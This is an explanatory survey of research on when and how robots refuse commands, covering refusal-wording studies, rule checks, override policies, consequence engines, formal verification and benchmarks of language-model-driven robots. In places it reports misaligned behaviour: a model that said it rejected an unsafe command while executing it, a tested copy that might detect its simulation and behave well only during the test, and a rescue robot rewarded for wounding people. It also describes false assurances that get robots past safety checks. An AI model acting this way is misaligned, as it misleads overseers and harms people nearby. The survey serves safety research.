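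Fifty-eight people recruited through Mechanical Turk watched videos in which the robot Pepper teaches two students the game Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call, and the other asks Pepper either for a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet. Pepper responds with a question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or with a rebuke that calls the request wrong. Every participant watched all four combinations of request and response, in varying orders, and rated each on scales from 0 to 100. On the harshness scale, 50 meant just right.

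| Request | Pepper asks a question | Pepper gives a rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| A hint | About right (Bayes factor 1.43) | Too harsh (88,850) |
| A look in the wallet | Not harsh enough (2.65) | About right (2.96) |

All four results fit the hypothesis, but the evidence is strong only for people's dislike of a rebuke for a small offence. That was also the only combination that clearly made Pepper less likeable. Jackson, Wen and Williams therefore suggest that a robot should err on the side of mildness. When the offence is serious, however, a mild response can seem far too polite. People rated the politeness of the question about the wallet at 67 on a scale where 50 was ideal. Some of that excess was not due to the question, since they had rated Pepper's politeness at about 60 before it refused anything.

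The wording made no noticeable difference to how permissible people thought it would be for Pepper to comply, unlike in the experiments on clarification requests. The researchers' explanation is that neither reply implied a willingness to obey. But participants saw each request twice, so they may instead have repeated their earlier rating.

Briggs and colleagues describe a follow-up with 118 participants that also varied the gender of the person in the video and the apparent gender of the robot. Men liked the robot more after a strong refusal if it presented as male, but less if it presented as female. If designers tuned refusals to maximise such ratings, they would make robots with a woman's voice refuse less firmly. Designers can use ratings to predict when a reply will annoy people, but they still have to decide whether the robot should avoid annoying them.

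### An order that is wrong and too difficult

Sometimes a robot has both a moral reason to refuse an order and a practical one, that it can't carry the order out. If it gives only the moral reason, the person may think it could have obeyed, and if it mentions only its inability, the person may think it has no moral objection. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Hanson, Briggs and colleagues asked people which reasons they wanted to hear.

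In their videos, a small Nao robot stands between a woman asleep and somebody who tells it to push, drop or throw a cup onto her. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. This gives nine orders, with three levels of wrongness and three of difficulty. Each of the 97 participants saw three of them. After each order, they watched the robot refuse in four ways and chose the best reply:

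- It would be wrong: 132 of 291 choices.
- It would be wrong, and the robot would probably or possibly fail: 126.
- No explanation: 20.
- The robot would probably or possibly fail: 13.

Nearly nine in ten choices included the moral reason. People's choices hardly varied with how wrong or difficult the order was, and for each factor the data favored no effect over an effect by more than 7,000 to 1. Some people may have settled on a kind of answer after the first video and kept to it.

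The result is evidence against the order of Briggs and Scheutz's checks, in which the robot checks whether it knows how to do something before checking whether it is permissible. Suppose somebody tells their robot to throw coffee at a colleague, and the robot has no routine for throwing. It replies that it doesn't know how, without checking whether the action is forbidden. The speaker might reasonably offer to teach it. A designer could avoid this by having the robot compare the requested action with the list of forbidden actions even when it has no way to perform it.

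Hanson and colleagues conclude that robots should always give the moral reason for refusing and mention inability selectively. It's unclear from their numbers when to mention it, since about as many people wanted both reasons for an easy action as for a hard one. The participants' comments are more useful. One pointed out that a user who learns the robot can't throw accurately will also know not to ask it to throw something away. Others thought mentioning inability would discourage the person from asking again. Those who wanted only the moral reason objected that how accurately the robot throws shouldn't decide whether it throws liquid at people.

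The experiment probably understated the value of information about ability, because participants had already read what the robot could and couldn't do. For the easiest action, the robot also cited a 10% chance of failure, which is a poor reason to refuse. The results may not apply to minor breaches of etiquette, because even the orders involving the empty cup averaged 4.7 on a seven-point scale of wrongness.

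### Refusals chosen by a language model

A language model could replace the hand-written functions that word DIARC's refusals. Briggs and colleagues advised against this, at least when the model generates text without explicitly modelling how people will interpret it. In *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection*, Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek (2024) tested how people would judge the choices of GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

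Researchers wrote eight scenes in which a person asks a robot to break a norm. In one, a student asks a robot teacher for an answer during an exam, and in another, a friend asks the robot to order carrot cake for someone who hates it. GPT-4 ranked five prepared replies: agreeing, refusing without a reason, and refusing while citing the situation, the robot's role, or both. It ranked agreeing last in seven scenes and second to last in the other.

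The researchers then gave each of 100 people one scene, without mentioning a language model. Eighty-one thought the robot should refuse. Some of the other 19 commented that a robot should obey people whatever they ask. When participants chose the most important reason for refusing, 64 picked a different one from GPT-4, but 80 rated GPT-4's preferred reply appropriate or highly appropriate.

People's ratings of a refusal depended more on whether they agreed that the robot should refuse than on whether they agreed with its reason. Those who thought it should refuse rated the refusal 4.21 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.37 among those who thought it should obey. The Bayes factor for this difference was 135. The Bayes factor for agreement about the reason was 0.26, so the data fit "no effect" nearly four times better than an effect. People seem to tolerate a reason that they wouldn't have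 given themselves. Wen and colleagues add that the robot's reply may have persuaded some participants.

This is weak evidence that GPT-4 can tell right from wrong. The researchers considered every request a violation, so a model that refused everything would have done equally well. GPT-4 also chose from sentences that people had written for it. Benchmark tests are the way to measure how often language models refuse when they control a robot.

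Participants also wrote their own replies for the robot. Of the 57 replies that explained a refusal, 32 referred to the situation and only 8 used openly moral terms such as "unethical" or "unfair". But a robot may be able to make a moral objection without such terms. For example, reminding a student that this is an exam implies that giving the answer would be cheating. The replies therefore may not conflict with the strong preference for moral reasons in Hanson's experiment.

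Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, compared robots' refusals with obedience. They needed data on trust for the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark they were building, a simulation in which programs learn when to refuse risky orders. Their 54 participants, mostly young people in Ukraine, read ten short scenes. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. For each scene, participants saw one of three robot responses, chosen at random, and rated it from 1 to 7.

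Trust averaged 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern for people's safety, and 6.20 when it refused and offered a safer alternative, such as fetching a dolly. Participants judged the alternative safest and the expression of concern most empathic. Nobody rated a plain refusal, so the study can't show that adding concern or an alternative increased trust. Every order was also clearly dangerous, and people may trust a robot much less when it refuses an order they consider safe.

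When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed the simulated program's options to ask a question or propose an alternative, the share of risky orders that it obeyed with harmful results rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. Part of the benefit of these options comes from the simulation's design, in which each question halves the noise in the program's estimate of the risk. A real person's answer might increase the error in that estimate.

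### How new information reverses a refusal

People sometimes accept a robot's objection. Briggs and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants told a Nao robot, controlled by a hidden operator, to knock over towers made of soda cans. The Nao protested when they chose the red tower, which they had seen a robot finish building. If they insisted, it protested again and eventually showed distress, then obeyed after three repeated requests.

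Nearly everyone who had first chosen the red tower sent the robot to a different one after it protested. Many later returned to the red tower, but between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot had given all its refusals. Similar effects appeared when a different robot had built the tower, when the robot wasn't humanoid and when it communicated by text. These results are better evidence of how people behave than ratings of videos are, although knocking over cans is not a serious wrong.

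That robot gave in to persistence, but in Briggs and Scheutz's demonstration at the edge of a surface, repeating the order to walk forward did not work. The robot replied, "But, it is unsafe." The person then said, "I will catch you." The robot answered, "Okay", and walked forward when the person gave the order again.

The rule about danger allows for this. In simplified form, it is

ahead(noSupport) ∧ ¬exception ⇒ possibly(harmed(self))

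The robot presumably adds the person's promise to its beliefs as an exception. Its software can then no longer infer that walking forward might cause harm, so the robot is no longer permitted to decline and adopts the goal. The sonar check inside the walking routine would presumably still have detected no support, and Briggs and Scheutz don't explain how the robot got past it.

A person can also answer a refusal by explaining why the task is worth the danger. Briggs and colleagues imagine a robot on Mercury that declines to collect selenium because corrosive vapours would damage it. An engineer replies that without the selenium the crew can't restore power and may die, and the robot goes. The rule above couldn't handle that answer, because it allows for exceptions to the danger but has no way to weigh damage to a robot against human lives.

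### When the new information is false

Gephardt Daily's *‘I’m Sorry, I Can’t Do That’* describes a second demonstration, in which a robot called Shafer refused to walk into a wall of stacked objects until a person told it that the obstacle was "not solid". Shafer then walked forward and knocked the wall over. The assurance was roughly right about the danger to Shafer, but it didn't address the damage to the wall.

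A passed check guarantees that an action is permissible only if the robot's beliefs are correct when the simulation starts. If the robot believes what it hears, a speaker can change those beliefs. Suppose a care robot may give medication only with a supervisor's permission, and a resident falsely tells it that the supervisor has just agreed. The rule is still in force and the simulation works as designed, but the robot hands over the drug without approval. A more detailed simulation wouldn't help, because it would start from the same false belief.

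The robot could test some claims itself, by pushing gently on the wall or contacting the supervisor. A promise to catch the robot is harder to test, because the robot learns whether the person will keep it only by falling. The software should at least discard the exception once that walk is over, or the robot might step off the table the next day with nobody there.

Scheutz described another defence in 2024, in Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*. His laboratory's robots give people different levels of access and accept new facts only from trusted speakers. He says this control is built in and cannot be circumvented.

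In a third demonstration, reported by Armbrecht (2015), somebody asked a robot named Dempster to disable its obstacle detection, and it replied, "You are not authorized to do that." Restricting commands alone would not stop the same person from getting Dempster to walk into the obstacle, because they could tell it that the obstacle wasn't solid. The limit on who may add facts prevents this.

Relying on trust in the speaker doesn't deal with honest mistakes. A trusted nurse may wrongly believe that a patient has no allergies. The robot must also recognise who is speaking, so someone who convincingly imitates the nurse's voice might gain the nurse's access. And trust in a person rarely covers every subject. The nurse's word should count for more on medication than on whether a shelf will hold the robot's weight.

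A robot that accepts facts only from trusted people can miss true warnings. A stranger who warns it that the floor is wet is probably right. A designer could let anyone add a fact that gives the robot a reason to stop, while letting only trusted people add a fact that removes such a reason. But pranksters could then halt the robot with false warnings, which would be a nuisance in a corridor and dangerous while it was lifting a patient.

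### When a person insists

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) consider when a robot should obey a person who has no new information but still wants it to comply. The position paper offers arguments and examples but no experiment.

They argue that people should be able to override a robot's refusal because machines are sometimes wrong and exist to carry out people's wishes. In their view, it would be irresponsible never to let a person have the last word. They give the example of a surgeon who considers a risky approach necessary when a medical robot refuses to take it.

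The case against is that the person who overrides the robot may not be the one who gets hurt. An operator could protect themselves at the expense of nearby workers, who have not agreed to the risk and can't cancel the order. Slavkovik and colleagues therefore make the answer depend on the reason for the refusal:

| Why the robot refuses | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task isn't feasible | No |
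| It is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| It is unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It is unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

The robot must first justify its refusal, for example by giving a safety analysis or by stating the norm at stake and the reason for it. To override the refusal, the person must then show that they have the authority and accept liability for the result. If the objection is moral or legal, the person and the robot would argue it in a structured dialogue.

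The categories overlap. Punching a student is both unethical and unsafe for another person, so two of the table's rules apply, and the stricter one would have to prevail. That doesn't help with wrongs that involve no physical danger. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails. Under the table, its user could override the refusal by accepting liability, which would do little for the people who lost their savings.

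The paper is also inconsistent about danger to the user. It allows users to accept such risks, but in another example, a robot guide dog refuses to cross because a driver is running a red light, and the paper does not let the blind owner override the refusal. The difference may be that the surgeon understands the risk and accepts it, while the owner can't see the car. An override could therefore depend on whether the person has understood the robot's objection, in which case the wording of the refusal would affect safety.

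The emergency exceptions bring back the problem of false assurances. If a passenger tells a robot taxi to drive off-road because someone in the back seat is dying, the taxi may have no evidence except the passenger's word. Asking for proof would take time that a dying person needs, but accepting the claim without proof would let anyone send the taxi off-road by claiming an emergency.

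## Robot trials and formal proofs for simulated physical consequences

When a person told the robot Shafer that the stacked objects in front of it were not solid, Shafer walked forward and knocked them over. A robot that computed how the objects would move could have predicted the collapse, unless the person's claim had changed its model of them. Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory have built robots that make such predictions with a consequence engine, which simulates the available movements and scores the results.

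### Choosing a movement by its scores

Winfield and colleagues explain their engine with the example of a robot and a person near a hole in the ground. The engine simulates each of the robot's four possible movements and gives the robot and the person separate danger scores. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's movement | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
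|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

The robot then chooses a movement. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the movement with the lowest danger score for the person.

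The person's scores here are 10, 10, 4 and 10. Because they aren't all equal, the robot chooses the action with the lowest score, moving ahead and right, and bumps into the person before she reaches the hole. The collision gives the robot itself a score of 4, although it would have been safe standing still. If the person were walking away from the hole, well clear of the robot, her score would be 0 in every row, and the robot would go left or stay still.

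A list of forbidden actions would handle this case badly, because a ban on colliding with people would rule out the only movement that saves her but allow the robot to stand still. DIARC's designers could forbid any state in which a person is in the hole, but its simulation steps through the robot's own actions and wouldn't predict where she was walking. The consequence engine simulates her movement as well as the robot's, so it can compare the results of doing nothing with those of the alternatives.

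The rule is also crude because it ignores the robot's own safety whenever the person's scores differ at all. Suppose one movement gave the person a danger score of 3 and the robot 10, while another gave the person 4 and the robot 0. The robot would choose the first and drive into the hole to lower the person's score by one point on an arbitrary scale.

### Trials with one and two in danger

Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with e-pucks, which are small two-wheeled robots. One robot, A, had the consequence engine, and another, H, stood in for the person. H drove straight towards a virtual hole that it couldn't detect, but swerved if its infrared sensors picked up an obstacle.

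The engine ran every half second. Its simulator worked about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of movement between decisions. Winfield and colleagues chose to simulate each action ten seconds ahead, which left time to test about 30 actions. Each action was a move to one point on a six-by-five grid covering a square metre around the hole and A's goal.

To score 30 actions, the researchers used a formula instead of hand-written scores. Points closer to A's goal scored better, and points inside the hole scored badly. When the simulation predicted that H would fall, a stronger term in the formula favoured points near H.

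A did little of this work on board. An overhead tracking system supplied the positions of the robots and the hole, and the simulation ran on a laptop connected by WiFi. The researchers had also programmed the map of the arena in advance, so A's simulation could not have accounted for a new obstacle.

When A was alone, it avoided the hole every time, even though the direct route to its goal led into the hole. When H was also heading for the hole, A drove towards H, H swerved away, and A continued to its goal. This worked in every run, though Winfield and colleagues don't give the number of runs.

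They then added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. Over 33 runs, A rescued at least one of the two in about 58% and both in 9%. Those percentages correspond to these counts:

| Stand-ins rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

A rescued 22 of the 66 stand-ins. In one run that Winfield and colleagues describe, the engine favoured neither H nor H2, so A tried to reach both, was too late for either, and then turned round and drove to its goal.

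The partial successes came from noise in the robots' starting positions and start times, which sometimes led the engine to detect danger to one stand-in first. A went to that one, then to the other if there was time left. Winfield and colleagues left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis, not an engineering one. That is reasonable when the two people differ in some way that matters, but these two were in the same situation, so a coin toss would have been fair to both. It would probably also have rescued at least one of them much more often, since A never failed when only one was in danger.

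The rescues also depended on H's obstacle avoidance. A moved close to H without pushing it or holding it back, and H's own program made H swerve. A person looking at a phone might not swerve for a small robot, and might trip over it next to the hole.

### Predicting what somebody else will do

The engine simulated H as continuing in a straight line at its current speed. The real H wandered slightly, but each new simulation started from H's latest position, so the error shrank as A came closer. Winfield and colleagues rely on the same repetition to limit other differences between the simulated and real robots.

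Repeating the simulation works less well when people move faster. H covered 0.7 metres in ten seconds, so it moved only 3.5 centimetres in the half second between simulations. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 70 centimetres in that time, and can also turn round. The engine would need to run twenty times as often to keep the distance moved between simulations at 3.5 centimetres.

Predictions can also go wrong when the other party is making predictions too. Winfield and Blackmore (2021), in *Experiments in Artificial Culture*, describe two robots, each with a consequence engine, that had to pass each other. In four runs out of five, one turned aside first and they passed without trouble. In the rest, both turned into each other's way at the same time and went back and forth for a while before getting past. Each robot's prediction was reasonable when made. A household robot would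 face this problem constantly, because the people around it watch where it is going and adjust.

### A humanoid that could be told where to go

For *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) built a second version of the engine, which they call an Ethical Layer, for Nao, a humanoid robot. One Nao had the Ethical Layer, and another stood in for a person. The arena held two small tables, A and B, and the researchers designated one as dangerous. At the start of a run, the stand-in could say "Go to location A" or "Go to location B".

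About once a second, the robot went through these steps:

1. It inferred from the direction of the stand-in's gaze which table the stand-in was heading for.
2. It listed up to five places it could go itself: the two tables and three points along the stand-in's predicted path. It dropped any that it couldn't reach in time.
3. It simulated going to each place. In the simulation, both robots moved in straight lines and stopped if they came within half a metre of each other.
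4. It scored the results and chose a place.

The scoring starts from a measure of safety,

I = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the predicted final distance from the dangerous table in metres. Somebody who ends up at the table gets about 0.08, somebody 25 centimetres away gets 0.5, and somebody half a metre away gets 0.92. The robot calculates this number for the stand-in and for itself.

If the stand-in's safety score is 0.75 or less, meaning it would end up within about 36 centimetres of the dangerous table, the option's value equals that score. If the stand-in is safer than that, the value depends on the robot's own safety and on whether it is obeying an order, and obedience counts for more. The robot changes course only when the best option beats the next best by at least 0.2, because otherwise small measurement errors could make it switch back and forth.

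Vanderelst and Winfield wanted these numbers to reproduce the order of Isaac Asimov's three laws, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival last. They tested four situations:

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own goal was the dangerous table, and nobody gave an order | It went to the safe table |
| The stand-in ordered it to the dangerous table | It went to the dangerous table |
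| The stand-in walked towards the dangerous table | It stepped in the way, going closer to the danger than the stand-in did |
| The stand-in ordered it to the safe table, then walked towards the dangerous one | It stepped in the way, then carried out the order |

The robot behaved as intended in all four situations. Vanderelst and Winfield plotted the paths from five runs of the first situation, but they don't count successes and failures. The experiments show that the design can work, but not how often it would fail.

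The robot was also faster than the stand-in, walking at up to about 8 centimetres per second compared with about 3, which made the stand-in easier to intercept. Most people can walk faster than a Nao, so the robot would usually lack this advantage with a person.

The robot in this trial obeyed the dangerous order, whereas the Nao-sized robot in Briggs and Scheutz's demonstration refused to walk forward because there was no support ahead. Both robots predicted danger to themselves, but they responded differently because their designers had made different choices about whether an order outweighs that danger.

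### Movements and meanings

These engines choose among movements and do not interpret ambiguous commands. The e-pucks received no commands. The Nao listened for two fixed sentences, each of which named one place. Neither robot could have worked out what "the vase" referred to or asked which vase somebody meant.

A designer could still connect such an engine to a procedure like Clarify, which simulates the stated effects of every reading of an order. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that their layer could judge a goal, such as delivering a package to room 221, by simulating the actions it involves. Each reading of an ambiguous order could be one such goal. The robot would then find both that getting the plastic vase breaks no rule and that its arm would hit the fragile vase on the way.

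Time would limit how many readings of a command a robot could simulate. The e-puck's engine could simulate 300 seconds of movement in the half second it had for each decision. If fetching a vase takes a minute, that is enough for five readings, but only if the simulator runs at the same speed. It would probably be slower, because computing how an arm grips and lifts an object takes much more work than moving discs around a flat arena. However, a robot answering a command could take longer than half a second, because people will wait a few seconds for a reply.

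A combined system would also have a weakness that Dennis and Fisher found in the Nao version. The Nao's engine tried only a handful of places suggested by the ordinary control program, while the e-puck's tried every point on its grid. The Nao could protect the stand-in only because that program was set up to suggest points along the stand-in's path. In 2018, the Bristol researchers were trying to let the ethical layer request more options when it rejected all the suggested ones. Clarify similarly depends on the readings that reference resolution supplies.

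### What model checking proved

Trials cover only the runs that somebody carries out. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used model checking to check whether a consequence engine always follows its priorities. The proof about the aircraft program ETHAN used the same method.

The researchers rewrote the engine in Java because their model checker works on Java programs. The new version puts people's safety before the robot's. For each action, it adds up the danger scores of everything the simulator predicts will happen to people, and it keeps only the actions with the lowest total. If several are left, it keeps those with the lowest total for the robot. The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

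To check the engine separately from any particular world, Dennis and colleagues replaced the simulator with a source of arbitrary predictions. The engine had four actions to choose from, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action, and the model checker went through all 65,536 cases for the four actions together.

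Formal verification showed that the engine selects an action that it predicts will leave a person in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. It also showed that the engine selects an action that would put the robot in the hole only if every alternative would put the robot or a person in the hole or involve a person in a collision.

As with ETHAN, the theorem covers only what the simulator predicts, so a fall that the simulator misses doesn't contradict it. Dennis and colleagues say that any system with such an engine can perform only as well as its simulator. They assumed that a suitable simulator existed and that somebody had already settled the ethical priorities.

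A proof that the engine follows its priorities doesn't show that those priorities are good. The engine always puts people first, so it would send the robot into the hole to avoid lightly bumping someone. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language can't yet express exceptions to this order. Adding up scores also gives odd results. With the earlier paper's scores, three people in low-speed collisions total 12, which counts as worse than one person's fatal fall at 10.

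The engine also checks only one action ahead, so it might approve a harmless step that leaves the robot with only harmful choices. A planner that checks a whole sequence of actions, like the one that refused to take pictures in the washroom, can avoid some of these situations.

### A proof and a trial that disagree

Dennis and colleagues also model-checked the engine together with a small simulated world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. A robot and two people started along one side. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

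The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It couldn't prove that nobody fell, because the hole sometimes blocked the robot's straight-line path to a person in danger. Dennis and colleagues therefore proved only that a person never fell whenever the robot believed that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them.

They point out that this need not be true when both people are in danger at once, since the robot would have to leave one of them. It happened to hold in this layout because the robot's first move always took it to the same far corner, and from there the hole blocked its way to person 2 whenever both needed help.

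A second program calculated that person 1 never fell into the hole and person 2 fell with a probability of 0.71875. At least one person therefore stayed out in every run, and both did in about 28%. With the real e-pucks, at least one person stayed out in 58% of runs, and both did in 9%.

Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference to the grid's crudeness, which lets the robot cross the whole arena in one move, and to the different behaviour of the people in it. The comparison therefore does not cleanly measure how far simulation departs from reality, but it is still a useful warning about precise numbers. The probability is exact to five decimal places for the grid, yet anyone who had used it to forecast the trials would have expected at least one rescue in every run, and A made none in 14 of the 33.

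The proofs don't cover the program that ran on the e-pucks either. It was written in Python and added up weighted scores, so a large benefit to one party could in principle outweigh a harm to another. The Java version rules out such trade-offs. Dennis and colleagues say the weights in the original also prevented them, but they did not prove it.

### Testing a copy of the robot

Model checking of this kind needs a program that people can read and rewrite, but a robot that has learned its behaviour may contain no explicit rules to check. In *The “big red button” is too late*, Arnold and Scheutz propose a way to test such a robot without looking inside it. They were responding to research on emergency stop switches, which they think act too late because somebody has to notice the harm before pressing the button.

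Their proposal puts a small testing program, the "ethical core", between the robot's hardware and the software that controls it. The control software runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the core can copy or stop at any time. A test would go like this:

1. At an unpredictable moment, the core adjusts a simulated world until it produces the same sensor readings as the real one.
2. It copies the robot's entire control software and connects the copy to the simulated world. The original keeps working in the real one.
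3. It gives the copy a goal in a scene that raises an ethical problem with a known right answer.
4. If the copy responds well, the core deletes it and the robot carries on.
5. If the copy responds badly, the core stops both the copy and the original. A simple backup program brings the robot's body into a safe position before switching it off.

Arnold and Scheutz give the example of a rescue robot that earns rewards for reporting the locations of wounded people. It learns that it can earn more by wounding healthy people and reporting them. A simulated disaster with a healthy person in it could reveal this before the robot meets one in a real disaster.

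Clarify checks one order just before the robot acts on it, whereas the ethical core periodically checks the robot's general behaviour in scenes that may be unrelated to its current order. If the ethical core ran once an hour, a robot could carry out many harmful orders between tests. But it needs no stored pre-conditions or post-conditions, so it could work on a robot whose movements come from a neural network.

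The test must remain secret from the robot. Arnold and Scheutz compare the problem to Volkswagen's cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. If the simulated copy of the robot detected the simulation, it could behave well until the test ended, and the original, which has the same software, would stay in service.

One argument is that cheating would be hard because a program can easily generate a dilemma along with its answer, while finding the answer from the scene alone takes much more computation. But the copy wouldn't have to solve the dilemma to cheat. It might notice that shadows fall in the wrong direction, and then do as little as possible until they looked right again.

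Arnold and Scheutz say that the test sets a high bar, but passing it doesn't guarantee that the robot is ethical. They also list difficulties such as making the scenes similar enough to what the robot will meet, and judging actions whose harm takes a long time to appear. They would prefer a robot with explicit principles that people can verify, and offer the ethical core for cases where that isn't available. The scene generator can also have the wrong answer for a scene, and the core will then shut down a robot that behaved well, perhaps in the middle of a rescue.

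Tufts University applied for a patent on the idea. The application, *Systems And Methods For Ensuring Safe, Norm-conforming And Ethical Behavior* (Scheutz and Arnold, 2020), adds that the testing layer could take control of the robot instead of shutting it down. One version of the claim excludes machine learning from the testing layer, which would keep that layer from changing its own behaviour. Tufts Now reported in April 2024 that Scheutz had recently received the patent. Neither that article nor Arnold and Scheutz's paper reports a trial, so they leave untested whether the copy could be fooled into taking the simulation for reality and how many bad robots the system would catch.

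### Simulators that notice damage

*OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) points out that most robot simulators still compute forces and motion but not the damage that results. A simulated robot can slam a wine bottle onto a table without breaking it, and so succeed at the task of putting the bottle on the table. Arnold and Scheutz had been more optimistic about simulators. They wrote that game engines had become realistic enough for designers to test a robot completely in simulation and then use it in the real world with almost no changes.

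The DamageSim software gives the robot and every object a "health" value, from 100 for undamaged to 0 for completely damaged. An object made of several parts has the health of its most damaged part. At each simulation step, DamageSim calculates the new damage from forces, temperature and liquids and subtracts it from the health value.

For forces, the calculation has two stages. DamageSim first separates the contact forces on a part into those along the direction in which its motion is changing, F∥, and those across it, F⊥. Roughly speaking, F∥ is large in a crash or a fall, and F⊥ is large when something squeezes an object that can't move. The load on the part is

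ε = αF∥ + βF⊥

where α and β express how sensitive it is to each. A paper cup, for instance, survives a fall better than a squeeze, so its β would be high. The damage in that step is then

d = Λ · max(ε − E, 0)

where E is the load that the part can bear without harm and Λ is how quickly damage builds up beyond it.

Suppose a gripper holds a vase still, with its two fingers pressing from opposite sides at 15 newtons each. The forces cancel, so the vase doesn't move, but DamageSim adds their magnitudes, which gives F⊥ = 30. If β is 1, E is 20 and Λ is 0.5, the vase loses 5 points of health per step and breaks after 20 steps. If the fingers press with 10 newtons each, the load is 20, which is no more than E, so the vase loses no health however long the gripper holds it.

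Heat and liquids work similarly. An object takes damage when its temperature leaves a safe range, or when too many particles of liquid touch it. A frying pan can get much hotter than a plastic toy before it takes damage.

Balaji and colleagues built 32 household tasks on top of this, 17 in one simulator and 15 in another. Each task can be done quickly, causing damage, or more carefully, without damage. They report that people operating a simulated robot by remote control demonstrated the tasks more safely when they could see the damage as it happened. They also trained robots in simulation to avoid damage, tested some of them in the real world, and report that those robots behaved more safely there.

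A simulator that tracks damage could improve the moral check described by Jackson and Williams. Instead of forbidding the robot to get the fragile vase, the rule could forbid any plan that lowers the vase's health value. The robot could then fetch the vase when the simulation showed a gentle enough grip, and would refuse when it showed a crash. A single rule of this kind would also cover every other object in the house, including those near the one the robot was reaching for.

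However, the health value can't replace the rest of the rules. It measures damage to objects and the robot, but not harm to people. It also treats all damage alike, so if someone asked the robot to crack an egg into a bowl, the broken egg would count as damage like any other.

### Where a physics simulation goes wrong

Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that DamageSim relies on approximations. Simulators that compute how cracks spread through a material need details about each material that robot simulators don't have. DamageSim is meant to distinguish safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour, not to predict exactly how an object would break. Somebody has to choose E and Λ for each part, and if they set the limit for a cracked vase as if it were sound, the robot will squeeze too hard.

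Only one of the two simulators tracks temperature and liquids, so in the other a robot could pour water over a laptop without lowering the laptop's health. Even the simulator that tracks temperature records only one value for each object, so it can't represent a pan with a hot base and a cool handle.

The length of a simulation step also affects how soon the vase breaks. As the formula stands, the squeezed vase loses 5 points per step, however short the step is. It breaks in a fifth of a second at 100 steps per second, but in a tenth of a second at 200 steps per second unless the designer also halves Λ.

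A learned world model avoids some of this work. It is a neural network trained on recordings of past events to predict what will happen next. Given the camera's current view and a planned arm movement, it might produce a short video of the result. Nobody has to enter a breaking point for each vase, and the model can learn effects that no programmer thought to include, such as a full glass spilling when the arm stops suddenly.

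A neural network that predicts outcomes as video may have few accidents in its training data, because the robots that record the data mostly handle things without breaking them. It may then predict an intact vase when the vase would actually break. Before a moral check can apply a rule about forbidden states, other software must also decide whether the vase in the last frame is cracked. A person who distrusts DamageSim can look up the limit it used for the vase, but a neural network has no such entry.

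For either kind of simulator, the most useful test is to carry out the same movements in simulation and in reality and compare the results. A designer needs to know how many of the harmful movements the simulator approved, because the overall share of correct predictions can mislead. If 5 movements in 100 cause damage, a simulator that always predicts "no damage" is right 95% of the time but approves all five harmful movements, so it is useless as a safety check.

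## Benchmark tests of robots driven by language models

A language model that controls a robot learns during training what counts as harmful. This knowledge is spread over billions of numbers, none of which stands for a particular rule or effect, so there is no list of forbidden actions or stored post-conditions for a person to inspect.

When Jackson and Williams's explicit algorithm approves a reading of an order, the result depends on a short list of assumptions that anyone investigating an accident can check one by one. A language model's decision to carry out an order comes with no such list, and the model's explanation may not match what it does. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) reports one model's response to a command to move forward at 50% speed when a person was 0.6 metres away and the limit was 30%. The model replied that it had rejected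 the command, but it had issued the movement at 50%.

Researchers therefore have to use tests to estimate how often a model refuses. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tests. It measures the refusal rate for those cases, and the rate may differ in other cases.

*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) examines robot models like OpenVLA, which can't refuse a command because they output only movements. Any check has to come from outside the model, for example from a program that screens the instruction first. Such programs catch mostly openly harmful requests and tend to miss ordinary acts requested for a harmful reason.

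### The same models in text and in control of a robot

Sun, Leet and colleagues (*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, 2026) built a benchmark called RoboHarm to test whether a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation also refuses it when controlling a robot. They tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on five scenes with a two-armed robot. One instruction is openly violent, although the target is a doll. The other four sound ordinary but are dangerous because of what the objects are and where the robot would put them.

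Each model received the same five instructions in several ways. In text, a user either named the objects and asked for step-by-step directions, or told the model that it controlled a robot and asked for its plan. In simulation, the model either wrote a program from ready-made pick-and-place commands or moved the robot directly, using images from its cameras.

| How the model was used | Share of requests refused |
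|---|---|
| Text, giving instructions to a user | 73% |
| Text, planning for a robot it supposedly controls | 84% |
| Simulation, writing a program without images | 25% |
| Simulation, positioning the gripper | 19% |
| Simulation, positioning the gripper with a list of the objects | 18% |
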